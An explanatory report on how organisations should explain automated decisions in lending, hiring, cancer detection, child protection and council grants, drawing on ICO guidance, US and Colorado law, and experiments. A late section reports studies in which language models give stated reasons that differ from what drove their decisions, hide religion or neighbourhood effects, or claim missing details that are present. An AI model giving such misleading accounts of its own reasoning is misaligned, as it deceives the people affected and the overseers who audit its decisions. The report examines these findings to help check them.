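A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers data from outside sources. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the credit score, which may not be the reason the lender refused the loan. The CFPB therefore says listing them doesn't satisfy the duty to give the lender's own reasons. Nadia could receive two lists that differ, and it would help if the lender told her which one to act on.

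The US rule is stronger than the UK's in one important way, because it also covers refusals by people. If Nadia had passed the scorecard and a loan officer had then refused her, a US lender would have to give reasons from the part of her record that the officer reviewed. If her score had been borderline and an officer had decided, the reasons would have to come from both the scorecard and the officer's assessment. Article 22C would cover neither refusal if the officer's review was genuine.

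### Which US statements still stand

The CFPB applied the rule to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders that use complex algorithms "must still provide a notice" with specific principal reasons, according to the passage quoted in Visbanking's *CFPB*. A lender couldn't excuse itself by saying it didn't understand its own model. In a second circular, on vague reason codes, the CFPB told lenders in 2023 not to pick the closest phrase from the checklist on its sample forms if that phrase didn't accurately describe the reason.

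The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew together. According to the National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB withdrew them because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance, and did not question what they said.

A lender would be unwise to treat this as permission to use a model it can't explain. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, which still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complex models. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* affects the statement of reasons.

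States can enforce the rule too. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had violated Regulation B by sending "inaccurate and non-specific" notices. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* reports that the notices allegedly missed the real reasons because of limits in the system's design. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) reports that Earnest denied the allegations, so the case shows what a state may pursue but doesn't show how a court would rule.

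Another allegation was that Earnest automatically refused people because of their immigration status. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that automatically refuses someone must disclose the particular fact that triggered the refusal. Four reasons from a scorecard would be useless to someone the lender had rejected before scoring.

The federal position on comparing groups has changed much more. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to look for *disparate impact*, meaning practices that harm one group more than another, whether or not the lender intended it. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community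 developers sued in October over this and the other two changes. US lenders now have less federal pressure to calculate the figures in the sixth section of Nadia's second layer, but they may still need them under state law, since Massachusetts also accused Earnest of causing unequal outcomes.

### What the US notice leaves out

The table compares the federal notice with what the ICO expects in its draft guidance on decisions that a system makes alone.

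| What Nadia might want | US federal notice | UK draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons without asking | Not guaranteed | Required |
| How each fact affected the decision | Not required | Expected |
| Whether a system made the decision | Not required | Required |
| What the refusal means for her | Not required | Required |
| How to have a person review it | Not required | Required |
| Where outside data came from | The credit agency's name | Recommended: whether another organisation's data influenced the decision |
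| Reasons for a refusal by staff | Required, at least on request | Outside these rules |

The most serious omission for Nadia is human review. She can learn from a US notice that a missed payment counted and which agency reported it, but federal law doesn't require the lender to have a person available to reconsider the decision. She would have to get the agency to correct its record and then apply again, and by then the flat would probably be gone.

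Colorado will fill some of these gaps from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a lender whose system materially influences a refusal has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how the applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the lender must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers assisted decisions as well as automatic ones. A lender can use its federal notice for this only if it adds whatever Colorado requires.

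Under Colorado's amended AI law, applicants can ask for the types, categories and sources of the data behind an AI refusal, and for instructions on requesting the data itself. Someone in Nadia's position might therefore need two more requests to see the missed payment. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes the law as requiring banks to show customers all the data, which is more than the text of the Act requires.

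The Act doesn't define how specific the reasons must be. Colorado's draft rules did, and like Regulation B they didn't allow a general reference to internal policies, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The state has since adopted its rules, which also set out when a company can decline a human review, as PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December. A lender with customers in Colorado should check the final wording before reusing an old list of reason codes.

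## Worked examples: hiring, cancer detection and child protection

For Nadia's refused loan, the reasons ranked first and fairness ranked last. The same procedure gives different rankings for a rejected job application, a hospital scan and a child taken into care. The 2020 guidance has examples of the first two, and the Alan Turing Institute later published one about children's social care. All the people in these cases are fictional.

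### Hiring: a CV that nobody reads

The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* describes a system that reads CVs and either rejects applicants or invites them to interview. In its training data, people who went to all-male schools often got well-paid executive jobs, so the system may learn to mark down applicants who aren't men. The ICO therefore adds a fairness explanation to the rationale and responsibility explanations. It says applicants may also want an impact explanation, and that a data explanation might help.

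Suppose Grace applies for a graduate analyst job. A system scores her CV 58 out of 100. The employer interviews people who score at least 65, and no recruiter opens her application. The employer will fill the job in two weeks.

An applicant turned down for an interview needs the rationale first, because she can't point out what the system missed unless she knows what it looked for. Fairness comes second. Responsibility comes third, because she needs to know whom to ask for a recruiter to read her CV while the job is still open. Data comes fourth because most of it came from her own CV, although the system may have misread it. Safety and performance comes fifth. Impact comes last, because she already knows she didn't get the interview and only needs to hear whether the score will affect other applications.

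### What employers have been telling candidates

Grace probably wouldn't get much of this in practice. In March 2026, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reported on over 30 employers that had voluntarily talked to the regulator. Many of these employers were probably letting systems make significant decisions alone. They often thought their staff were involved enough that the rules on automated decision-making didn't apply, so they hadn't put the legal safeguards in place.

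The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* gives examples of what candidates were told:

- One employer's privacy policy said that screening "may be automated", but not which tools it used or how they affected decisions.
- Some employers referred candidates to the tool supplier's privacy information, as if the supplier were accountable for the decision.
- An employer that used a chatbot for first interviews told candidates they could ask for human intervention, but had no process for handling the requests.

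The chatbot employer's explanation could do more harm than saying nothing, because a candidate might wait for a review that never comes.

This work wasn't an audit, and employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than most. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the work didn't cover what happened to candidates. Employers said rejected candidates rarely queried a decision, and the ICO couldn't tell why. One likely reason is that many didn't know they could, so the lack of queries isn't good evidence that employers' explanations work.

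The ICO says employers should tell candidates how they use a tool, what safeguards they have and how accurate it is. The advice on accuracy goes beyond the general legal rules, and the ICO saw no employers following it. Like Nadia's lender, an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. But it can have recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs and report how often they disagree with the system.

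It can also check whether the same CV always gets the same score. For *Humanless Resources*, the campaign group Privacy International sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms in early 2026. For a legal job, one platform, Talenteria, gave the same CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, which the group used in a later test, the same person could pass or fail.

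The group used free trial versions, and Talenteria has since updated its models. Talenteria (2026) also replied that qualified human reviewers may weigh the same CV differently. That's true, but an employer can easily run a CV through a system 20 times and use the average. A candidate who hears that she scored 5.5 will also assume that the score is fairly precise.

Some automatic rejections fall outside the rules because the system only applies a fixed yes-or-no test, such as whether someone has the right to work in the UK. The employer should still say which answer ruled the person out, in case they clicked the wrong box. This exception doesn't obviously cover "knockout" questions that an AI system marks. In one of Privacy International's tests, the expected answer listed five programming languages. The candidate named three of them along with some others, and got one star out of four and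 "No match".

### Fairness evidence that one candidate can use

Grace can learn as little about her own case from group statistics as Nadia could. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply to her employer in a year, and the system passes 500 of the men (10%) and 400 of the women (8%). A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the employer should investigate. But if the bias's only effect was to keep out 100 women who would otherwise have passed, it changed the result for just one in 46 of the rejected women, and Grace can't tell whether she is one of the 100.

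The same figures would pass the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats it as a sign of possible bias when one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. UK equality law has no such threshold, but in an earlier audit the ICO found that many suppliers of recruitment tools relied on the rule. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* describes this as worrying.

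Some employers may have no group figures. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* reports that many employers said they ran trials or monitored for bias, but the summary of findings says only a few regularly reviewed their outcomes.

Grace would learn more from a test of her own application. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a test of how protected characteristics affected a single decision. The auditor learns how many points those characteristics added or removed, whether they changed the result, and which details were responsible. In the paper's experiments, the changes for individual applicants added up to the gap between groups.

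One rerun isn't enough if scores vary as much as Talenteria's did. If Grace's score rose by half a point on a ten-point scale when the employer changed her name, that could easily be noise. The employer should score each version 20 times. If her real CV passed three times and the altered one 15 times, she would have good evidence that her name affected the result.

Even a clear result supports only a limited claim. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that one person's changed result doesn't directly show discrimination against the whole group. It also discusses Behm, who scored badly in a personality test. Besides knowing that a better score would have changed the decision, he needed to show that his mental illness had lowered the score and that the illness wasn't relevant enough to how well he could do the job.

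Another approach is to compare Grace with similar applicants. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) builds two groups of people who resemble the person complaining and compares their results. The answer depends on how many people the tester includes, how the tester measures similarity and how strong the evidence has to be. The tester also needs access to the system and its data, which Grace doesn't have.

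*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving people in her position a right to test the system themselves, by changing the inputs and seeing whether the decision changes. In a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithms, people with at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, compared with one of 11 for people without any. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding probably exaggerated it too, because in borderline cases Stewart counted people as having evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim, and people with stronger cases are more likely to be able to do that.

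In hiring, unlimited testing would also let applicants adjust their CVs until they passed. An employer could instead let a union or an adviser run a fixed number of tests on a rejected CV.

Grace's first layer might be:

> We won't be interviewing you for the graduate analyst job. A computer system scored your CV 58 out of 100, and we are interviewing people with at least 65. Nobody here has read your application yet. The main reason for your score is that the system found no experience of analysing data. If you have some, or we have missed something else, reply by 14 May and a recruiter will read your whole application before we fill the job. We scored your CV 20 more times and it never reached 65. Changing the details that suggest your sex made no real difference to your score. Last year the system passed 8% of women and 10% of men, and we are investigating why. This score won't affect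 other applications you make to us.

People will disagree about which details the employer should change. If it swaps Grace's girls' school for a boys' school and her score rises, the employer may argue that the score rose because the boys' school gets better exam results.

At an ICO roundtable, trade unions and civil society groups argued that employers should monitor aggregated data instead of focusing on whether specific people were treated fairly. They have a point, because an employer that chooses its own test for individual cases can reassure candidates one at a time while the overall gap persists. But monitoring aggregated data won't get Grace's CV reread within two weeks, so the employer should test individual cases as well.

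### Cancer detection: a scan that a doctor also reads

The guidance's medical example is a system that helps a radiologist find cancer in MRI scans. Its developers trained it on millions of images, but it may fail on a pattern that wasn't in those images, and a patient could suffer catastrophic harm. The ICO therefore treats the safety and performance explanation as a priority, alongside the rationale and responsibility explanations. It says a fairness explanation may matter too, for instance to show that the system works for different demographic groups.

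The ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, a longer version of the case, orders the types differently. Its first layer lists rationale, impact, responsibility, and then safety and performance, and its second lists data and fairness. The order within the first layer may not matter much in this case, because a clinician gives the explanation face to face and the patient can ask about anything.

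Suppose a GP sends Martin, who is 61, for a scan at a clinic that uses such a system. Safety and performance should come first, because he can't check the scan and needs to know how much to rely on the result. Impact is second, because he needs to know what happens next and how soon. Responsibility is third and rationale fourth. Fairness is fifth, unless the system works less well for people like him. Data is last, because he already knows the scan is his.

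Rationale ranks lower than in the ICO's example because the system is an opaque neural network, so Martin can't learn much about how it reached its result. The hospital uses extra tools to highlight the areas of the scan that most influenced the result, but the highlighting doesn't show why the system classified an area as cancer and not, say, a scar. The radiologist can give reasons, including other clinical evidence, so the rationale explanation should come mostly from the radiologist.

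This ranking also fits the transparency principles that the US, Canadian and UK medical device regulators (the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA) published in 2024 for devices that use machine learning. The regulators include patients among the people who may need information about a device. They want this information to cover the device's intended use, performance and limitations, but its logic only where available.

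The ICO's *Consider how to build and present your explanation* divides the information between two moments:

| Type | Before the diagnosis | Added after the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance | How the hospital tested the system and made it secure and reliable | How reliable the system was in this patient's case |
| Impact | How the result could affect the patient, including the distress of a false alarm | |
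| Responsibility | Who makes sure the system works, who makes the diagnosis and who can answer questions | |
| Rationale | Why the system's measurements make sense for detecting cancer | Whether the result makes sense for this patient, given what the doctor knows |
| Fairness | What the hospital did about unrepresentative data | Whether similar patients got consistent results |
| Data | Where the training data came from, and which of the patient's data the system will use | |

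The last column contains only what the hospital couldn't have said earlier, but after a worrying result, Martin will need to hear again what happens next and whom to ask.

### Turning test results into a statement for a patient

Developers usually report a system's *sensitivity*, which is the share of cancers it marks, and its *specificity*, which is the share of people without cancer whose scans it leaves unmarked. The chance that Martin has cancer if his scan is marked also depends on how common cancer is among the people the clinic scans.

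Suppose the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The table shows what would happen if a hospital used it to screen healthy people, and if Martin's clinic used it on its patients, who all have symptoms.

| For every 10,000 people scanned | Screening (1 in 100 has cancer) | Martin's clinic (20 in 100 have cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 90 | 1,800 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 200 |
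| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| People with marked scans who have cancer | 15% | 82% |
| People with unmarked scans who have cancer | 0.1% | 2.6% |

A marked scan is probably a false alarm in screening but probably shows cancer at the clinic. Telling patients that the system is "95% accurate" would hide this difference. In screening, where 1% of scans show cancer, a system that never marked anything would be right 99% of the time.

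The clinic's leaflet could say:

> A computer system and a radiologist both check every scan, including yours. At this clinic, of every 100 people whose scans the system marks, about 82 have cancer and 18 don't. Of every 100 people whose scans it leaves unmarked, about three have cancer, so the radiologist always makes the final decision.

The calculation assumes the system performs equally well in both places. It may not, because people with symptoms often have larger cancers that are easier to see. The clinic should replace the calculated figures with its own results once it has enough of them.

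The leaflet's reassuring figure, "about three", is less certain than its 82. If the 90% comes from a test with 100 cancers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Across that range, the 82 would hardly change, but the "about three" could be anything from two to four.

Results for smaller groups are even less certain. If only ten of those 100 cancers were in Black patients and the system found eight, its true sensitivity for Black patients could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Anyone giving an honest fairness explanation would say that the developers tested the system on too few Black patients to know whether it works as well for them.

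After the scan, Martin's first layer might be:

> Dr Shah has found an area on your scan that could be cancer. Our computer system marked the same area. You need a biopsy to find out, and we have booked it for Thursday at 10am. Of every 100 people we send for this biopsy, about 85 have cancer. Dr Shah decided that you need the biopsy, and can show you the scan and answer your questions today. You can also ask for a second doctor to read the scan.

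The figure of 85 comes from the clinic's biopsy records. The leaflet's 82 no longer applies to Martin, because a radiologist has now looked at the scan as well.

Deciding what to tell a patient is harder when the doctor and the system disagree. If a hospital that screens healthy people told them whenever the system marked something the radiologist dismissed, it would frighten hundreds of people, nearly all for no reason. But at Martin's clinic, most marked scans show cancer, so a second radiologist should look at any that the first one dismisses, and the clinic should tell the patient about the disagreement.

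### Child protection: a family with disputed records

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook for training staff, describes a council that uses a model to identify children at risk. The Smith family has asked why the council took their child into care. After a neighbour reported a concern, a care worker interviewed the neighbour and the family, looked at the model's score, and made the decision.

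The model adds up a weight for each fact about the family and converts the total into a probability. A total of zero means 50%, which is the threshold for "at risk". The Smiths' total is 2.24, or 90.36%. These facts raised it most in the workbook's calculation:

| Fact | Added to the total | What the records or the parents say |
|---|---|---|
| Two past referrals to social services | 2.08 | An angry neighbour made them after a dispute |
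| Contact with social services five years ago | 1.33 | It was unnecessary |
| One parent's criminal record | 0.41 | It came from a political demonstration 20 years ago |
| One parent unemployed | 0.37 | Not disputed |
| Public benefits | 0.36 | Not disputed |

The probability would be 54% without the two referrals, 44% without the criminal record as well, and 17% without all three disputed facts. The score therefore depends heavily on records that the parents can explain but the model can't interpret, although this doesn't show that the child was safe at home.

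Data and responsibility explanations therefore rank much higher here than they do for Martin. The parents need to see which records affected the decision, and they need someone with the authority to find out whether the referrals were malicious. Leslie and Briggs's checklist covers the rationale explanation, but for the Smiths responsibility should come first, data second and rationale third.

The responsibility explanation has to make clear who decided. In the workbook, the care worker determines that the child needs to go into care, but the model has also "determined" this. If the worker simply followed the score, human involvement would not be meaningful and the rules on automated decisions would apply. The parents will also need a solicitor, because a council in England usually needs a court order or the parents' agreement to keep a child in care.

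### Reasons that could mislead the parents

The council could easily explain the score wrongly to the Smiths, even though the model is simple. The workbook's chart of the most important facts ranks the earlier contact with social services above the referrals. It appears to use the weight for one referral, but the Smiths had two, which together added more to the score than any other fact.

Income is more confusing. The model subtracts 0.0002 for every pound a family earns, so the Smiths' £11,953 took 2.39 off their score. A council could truthfully say that their income lowered the score, but compared with a family earning £30,000, their low income raised it by 3.6, more than the referrals did. If the Smiths had earned just over £23,100, with everything else the same, the model wouldn't have marked their child as at risk. The council should tell the parents that their low income counted against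 them, and include the full calculation in the fairness explanation.

The parents also need to know what the model predicts. Its developers defined "at risk" as being taken into care within six months of a referral, so it predicts what the council would probably do, not whether someone will hurt the child. If the council wrongly removed children from poor families in the past, the model learned to give similar families higher scores. A high score is therefore a weak reason to take a child into care.

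The test results make the model look better than it is. Leslie and Briggs give it a precision of 86%, meaning that 86 in every 100 children it marked went into care. Together with the other published figures, this implies that nearly half of the children in the test data went into care. If the true share among referred children is five in 100, only about 27 in every 100 marked children would go into care, by the same arithmetic as for Martin's scan.

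Impact ranks fourth, fairness fifth, and safety and performance sixth. The council must tell the parents straight away where their child is and when they can visit, as it would after any removal. The rest of the impact explanation can wait a little, including that another referral would raise the family's score to 96%. The parents' solicitor will probably use the fairness and performance figures more than the parents will.

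A social worker should explain the decision in person and leave a written copy:

> Your child is with foster carers, and you can visit on Wednesday at 4pm. Helen Marsh, a social worker, made this decision with her manager after visiting you. Her reasons are [what she saw and heard, with dates]. She also used a computer score. It was high mainly because of two earlier reports to us, your contact with us five years ago, a criminal record and your low income. The score does not show whether the reports were true, and most children the system marks do not go into care. If any of these records is wrong or needs explaining, you can call Helen on 01632 960178. A manager who was not involved will review the decision by Friday. We never say who has contacted us about a family, and we sometimes leave out information to protect people. A solicitor can advise you before the court hearing on 9 June.

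The space in brackets is the most important part of the message. The workbook doesn't include what the care worker found in the interviews, so the Smiths would learn only about the score from it. If the council can't fill in the space, it can't give the Smiths a good reason for its decision.

### When a full explanation could endanger a child

The decision affects both the parents and the child, and their interests can conflict. Suppose a child tells a teacher that her father hits her. If the council repeats this to the parents, her father may punish her for it at the next visit. UK data protection law allows a council to withhold social work records if disclosing them would be likely to cause serious harm to the child or someone else. The council's lawyers should check each case.

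Leaving out the teacher's name may not be enough, because the parents may recognise a detail that only their daughter could have known. Even the number of referrals can reveal something, because parents who know about one and read that there were two may start looking for the second person.

An unusual silence can also reveal who called. If the council normally says that a neighbour called, but this time refuses to say who did, the parents may guess that it was their child. The last lines of the Smiths' message should therefore appear in every family's letter, even when the council has left nothing out. In the blocked bank account example, by contrast, the bank could safely tell a customer that it had withheld something in his case.

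For each fact it withholds, the council should record who might be harmed by disclosure and how, and still give the parents the rest of the explanation. If one detail is dangerous to reveal, the council shouldn't also hide the criminal record or the effect of income, which the parents already know about or could safely learn. The hardest cases are those where the dangerous fact is also the main reason for the decision. The parents can't answer an allegation they haven't heard, so in these cases the council should ask the court to decide what they can see.

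### The three rankings compared

| Type | Hiring (Grace) | Cancer detection (Martin) | Child protection (the Smiths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 1. She can show what the system missed | 4. The doctor's reasons matter more than the system's | 3. They need the social worker's reasons as well as the score's |
| Responsibility | 3. A recruiter must read her CV before someone else gets the job | 3. He needs a doctor to question | 1. Only a person can find out whether the reports were true |
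| Data | 4. Most of it came from her | 6. He knows it is his scan | 2. Three disputed records produced most of the score |
| Fairness | 2. She can't see how the system treated others | 5. It moves up if the system works less well for people like him | 5. Their solicitor can use the effect of income |
| Safety and performance | 5. The employer can't know how rejected people would have worked | 1. He can't check the scan himself | 6. One sentence is enough until a solicitor is involved |
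| Impact | 6. She knows she has lost the interview | 2. He needs to know what happens next | 4. Visits come first, and the effect on later scores can wait |

The rankings differ mainly because different people are able to catch the system's mistakes in each case. The Smiths know more about their records than the council does, so they need to see the data and reach someone who can act on what they say. Grace can check the facts in her CV, but only the employer can test whether her sex affected the score, so the employer has to run that test for her. Martin can't find a mistake in his scan, so he has to rely on test results and on his doctor. The seriousness of the decision explains much less of the difference, since the decisions about Martin and the Smiths are both serious.

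## How the choice goes wrong and how to check it

Grace, Martin and the Smiths need different explanations because they can catch different mistakes. An organisation can therefore learn much more about whether it chose well by finding out whether people catch mistakes with the explanation they receive than by asking whether they liked it.

In another fictional case, a council gives £400 hardship grants to people whose income is below £1,400 a month. Its AI system reads applicants' bank statements and refuses Leila because it counts a £300 loan from her sister as income. The council's explanation could fail her in five ways.

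| What goes wrong | What the council tells Leila | The sign | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team picks types that are cheap or flattering | "We test our system every month and it is 94% accurate." | Readers trust the council more but spot no more mistakes | Put first whatever helps a person find a mistake |
| The team describes the process when she needs the reason | "Our system compares your statements with our income rules." | The council could send the same paragraph to everyone it refuses | Name the facts that decided this case |
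| The team gives a reason that the system didn't use | "We refused you because of your savings." | Changing the stated fact doesn't change the result | Take reasons from the record of the decision, and rerun a sample |
| The team chooses once and never looks again | "Our income limit is £1,350", which was last year's limit | Staff keep correcting the letter on the phone | Decide in advance what will reopen the choice |
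| The council buys a system that can't supply the chosen types | "You scored 41." | Neither the council nor the supplier can explain the 41 | Ask for explanations of real cases before signing |

The sentences about accuracy and the income rules may both be true, but Leila wouldn't learn from them that the system had counted her sister's loan.

### Explanations that reassure without helping

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has published an experiment on this problem, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The experiment asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision about each one. Three of the decisions were wrongful refusals, and participants earned money for correct answers.

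All four groups received an explanation. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from, and the averages for past applicants. Another saw only the factors the algorithm had considered and how each one counted. The other two saw those factors with their sources and averages, and one of these also saw the exact rule. The table gives the results for the group that saw all the data and, for each other group, the difference from those results in percentage points.

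| Result | All the data | Factors | Factors with sources | Factors, sources and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging mistakes | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
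| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt better informed but made worse judgements. In one case, the algorithm ignored the fact that the applicant earned £280,000 a year. Belton and colleagues suspect that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible, but they didn't design the experiment to test that theory.

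This complicates the advice to give people specific figures, such as Nadia's score and the pass mark. Leila is probably still better off knowing the £1,400 limit, because her problem is wrong data, and showing people the rule made little difference to whether they caught wrong data. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that giving none works better. But a council that states its rule should also say what the rule leaves out, for example "We did not look at your rent or your debts", and ask whether anything else matters. Nobody in the experiment saw a sentence like that, so the council should test it.

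Smaller studies also found that people can feel better informed without understanding what they were told. In *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), 46 people read an explanation of a contact-tracing app, and only 29 got more than half of the comprehension questions right. Among those who got none right, the average rating of their own understanding still rose from 2.8 to 4. The study found no relationship between how well people understood the app and whether they trusted it.

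*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared pictures, rules and plain language as ways to explain an optimisation system. All three raised people's overall trust, but not their ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised trust and people's sense that they understood. A team that measured only trust and how well people felt they understood would call the explanations a success without knowing whether anyone had understood them correctly.

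*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave a single value with ones that gave a range. Only the ranges improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. This is a reason to tell Leila "any income below £1,400" instead of "an income of £1,399".

Wording can also sway people when the content stays the same. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) varied the tone of AI explanations about films, controversial topics and the risk of reoffending. Tone changed some people's decisions, and older people were more susceptible. The participants were using AI advice, not receiving a decision, but a warm and confident letter from a council could still discourage appeals, so the council should test the exact wording it plans to send.

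### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, whether it made the decision or is only drafting the letter that explains it. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it matches what caused the decision.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives reasons to doubt a language model's explanation of its own answer. The model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without information about how it reached that answer, and the explanation can change from one run to the next.

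The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Other models predicted a tested model's answer to one case from its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. A faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate.

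The explanations cut the predictors' errors by 11% to 37%, depending on the model. (A drop from 30% wrong to 24% wrong would be a 20% cut.) A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some self-knowledge. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

An explanation that helps on average isn't good enough for someone who gets one letter. If 6% of letters were that misleading, a council that sent 1,000 refusal letters would mislead 60 people. Mayne and colleagues didn't test refusal letters, and the models they used date from 2025. Newer models may do better, but that isn't safe to assume. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming a change that would reverse their own answer, by about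 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

A stated reason can also be true but leave out what changed the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models hiring, loan and university admission cases and changed one detail at a time. One model received two loan applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for refusing one was the applicant's debts compared with income, but it approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, this model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the result changed.

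The shifts in hiring were also small, about three to five points, and mostly favoured women and people with names associated with Black Americans. They matter for explanations because nobody could have found them by checking the stated reasons against the file.

The reasons given for decisions can be unfair even when the decisions look fair. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave each of 8,373 real US mortgage applications to four small open models twice, changing only the neighbourhood details. One model refused the two versions at almost the same rate. But among applications it refused in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason, which an applicant can't dispute, for 51% of the versions from a mainly Hispanic area of New York and 8% of those from a mainly White area.

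The models in Agarwal and colleagues' audit also cited applicants' credit history as a reason for rejection, although the researchers had given them no information about it. Telling the models to avoid discrimination made some of their reasons vaguer. Lenders are more likely to use larger models, give them fuller files and perhaps have a person review the decisions, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for real lenders. But the audit shows that comparing approval rates isn't enough.

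The simplest mistake to look for is a claim that something is missing when it isn't. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and to say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing item was in the profile. Grace's employer told her that the system had found no data analysis experience. Before an employer sends a reason like that, someone should search the CV for the experience said to be missing.

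### Checking the reasons

The safest arrangement is for the system that makes the decision to record its reasons, and for a language model to do no more than put them into plain English. Either way, the council can take 100 letters at random and do four things:

1. Compare every fact in the letter with the file.
2. Correct or change the main reason in a copy of the case and run it again. If the score hardly moves, the reason is doubtful.
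3. Change facts that the letter doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name or postcode. If the result changes, the letter left out something important.
4. Run some cases again without changing anything, to see how much the results vary by chance.

The council should decide beforehand what counts as passing, because reasonable tests can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common tests. One checks whether the stated facts alone are enough to produce the result, and another checks whether the result changes when those facts are removed.

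Suppose the council refuses anyone with an income over £1,400 or savings over £6,000, and an applicant is over both limits. "Your income is too high" passes the test of being enough, since his income alone would have led to a refusal, but it fails the removal test, because the council would still have refused him for his savings. He wants to know whether correcting his income would get him the grant, so the removal test suits him better. Shanklin and colleagues cite work showing that providers can use this kind of ambiguity to pick explanations that are hard to contest. A council could do the same by choosing its test after seeing the results.

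### Systems that can't explain, and choices that go stale

Many organisations buy their AI systems. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of 63% among US mortgage lenders that use AI. The ICO (2020) accepted in its summary of consultation responses that its draft guidance had focused on organisations that build their own systems, and it added advice for those that don't.

Before signing a contract, the council could give each supplier 20 past cases, including some it knows were decided wrongly, and ask for the explanations people would receive. It should also secure the right to rerun altered cases and to be told about every new version of the model. If it has already bought a system that only produces a score, it can have staff make the decisions from the evidence and explain their own reasons, or stop using the system for decisions that matter. It shouldn't ask a language model to guess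 the reasons for a score.

A good choice of explanations can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Suppose more of the council's applicants start doing casual work, with income that varies from week to week. The system will probably misread more of their statements, so the data explanation should become more prominent. Respondents to the ICO's draft asked for advice on *model drift*, meaning a loss of accuracy as the world changes, and the ICO added some. A team that monitors drift should review the letters as well as the model.

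### The case for saying less

Organisations often object to detailed explanations because of gaming, secrecy or cost. ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports that all three came up at the ICO's 2019 roundtables, where participants were generally confident that they could explain their systems technically. Some of the worry comes from a misunderstanding. Many respondents to the ICO's draft thought they would have to give every person all the information it listed. The ICO replied that organisations should consider all of it but needn't include it all in every explanation.

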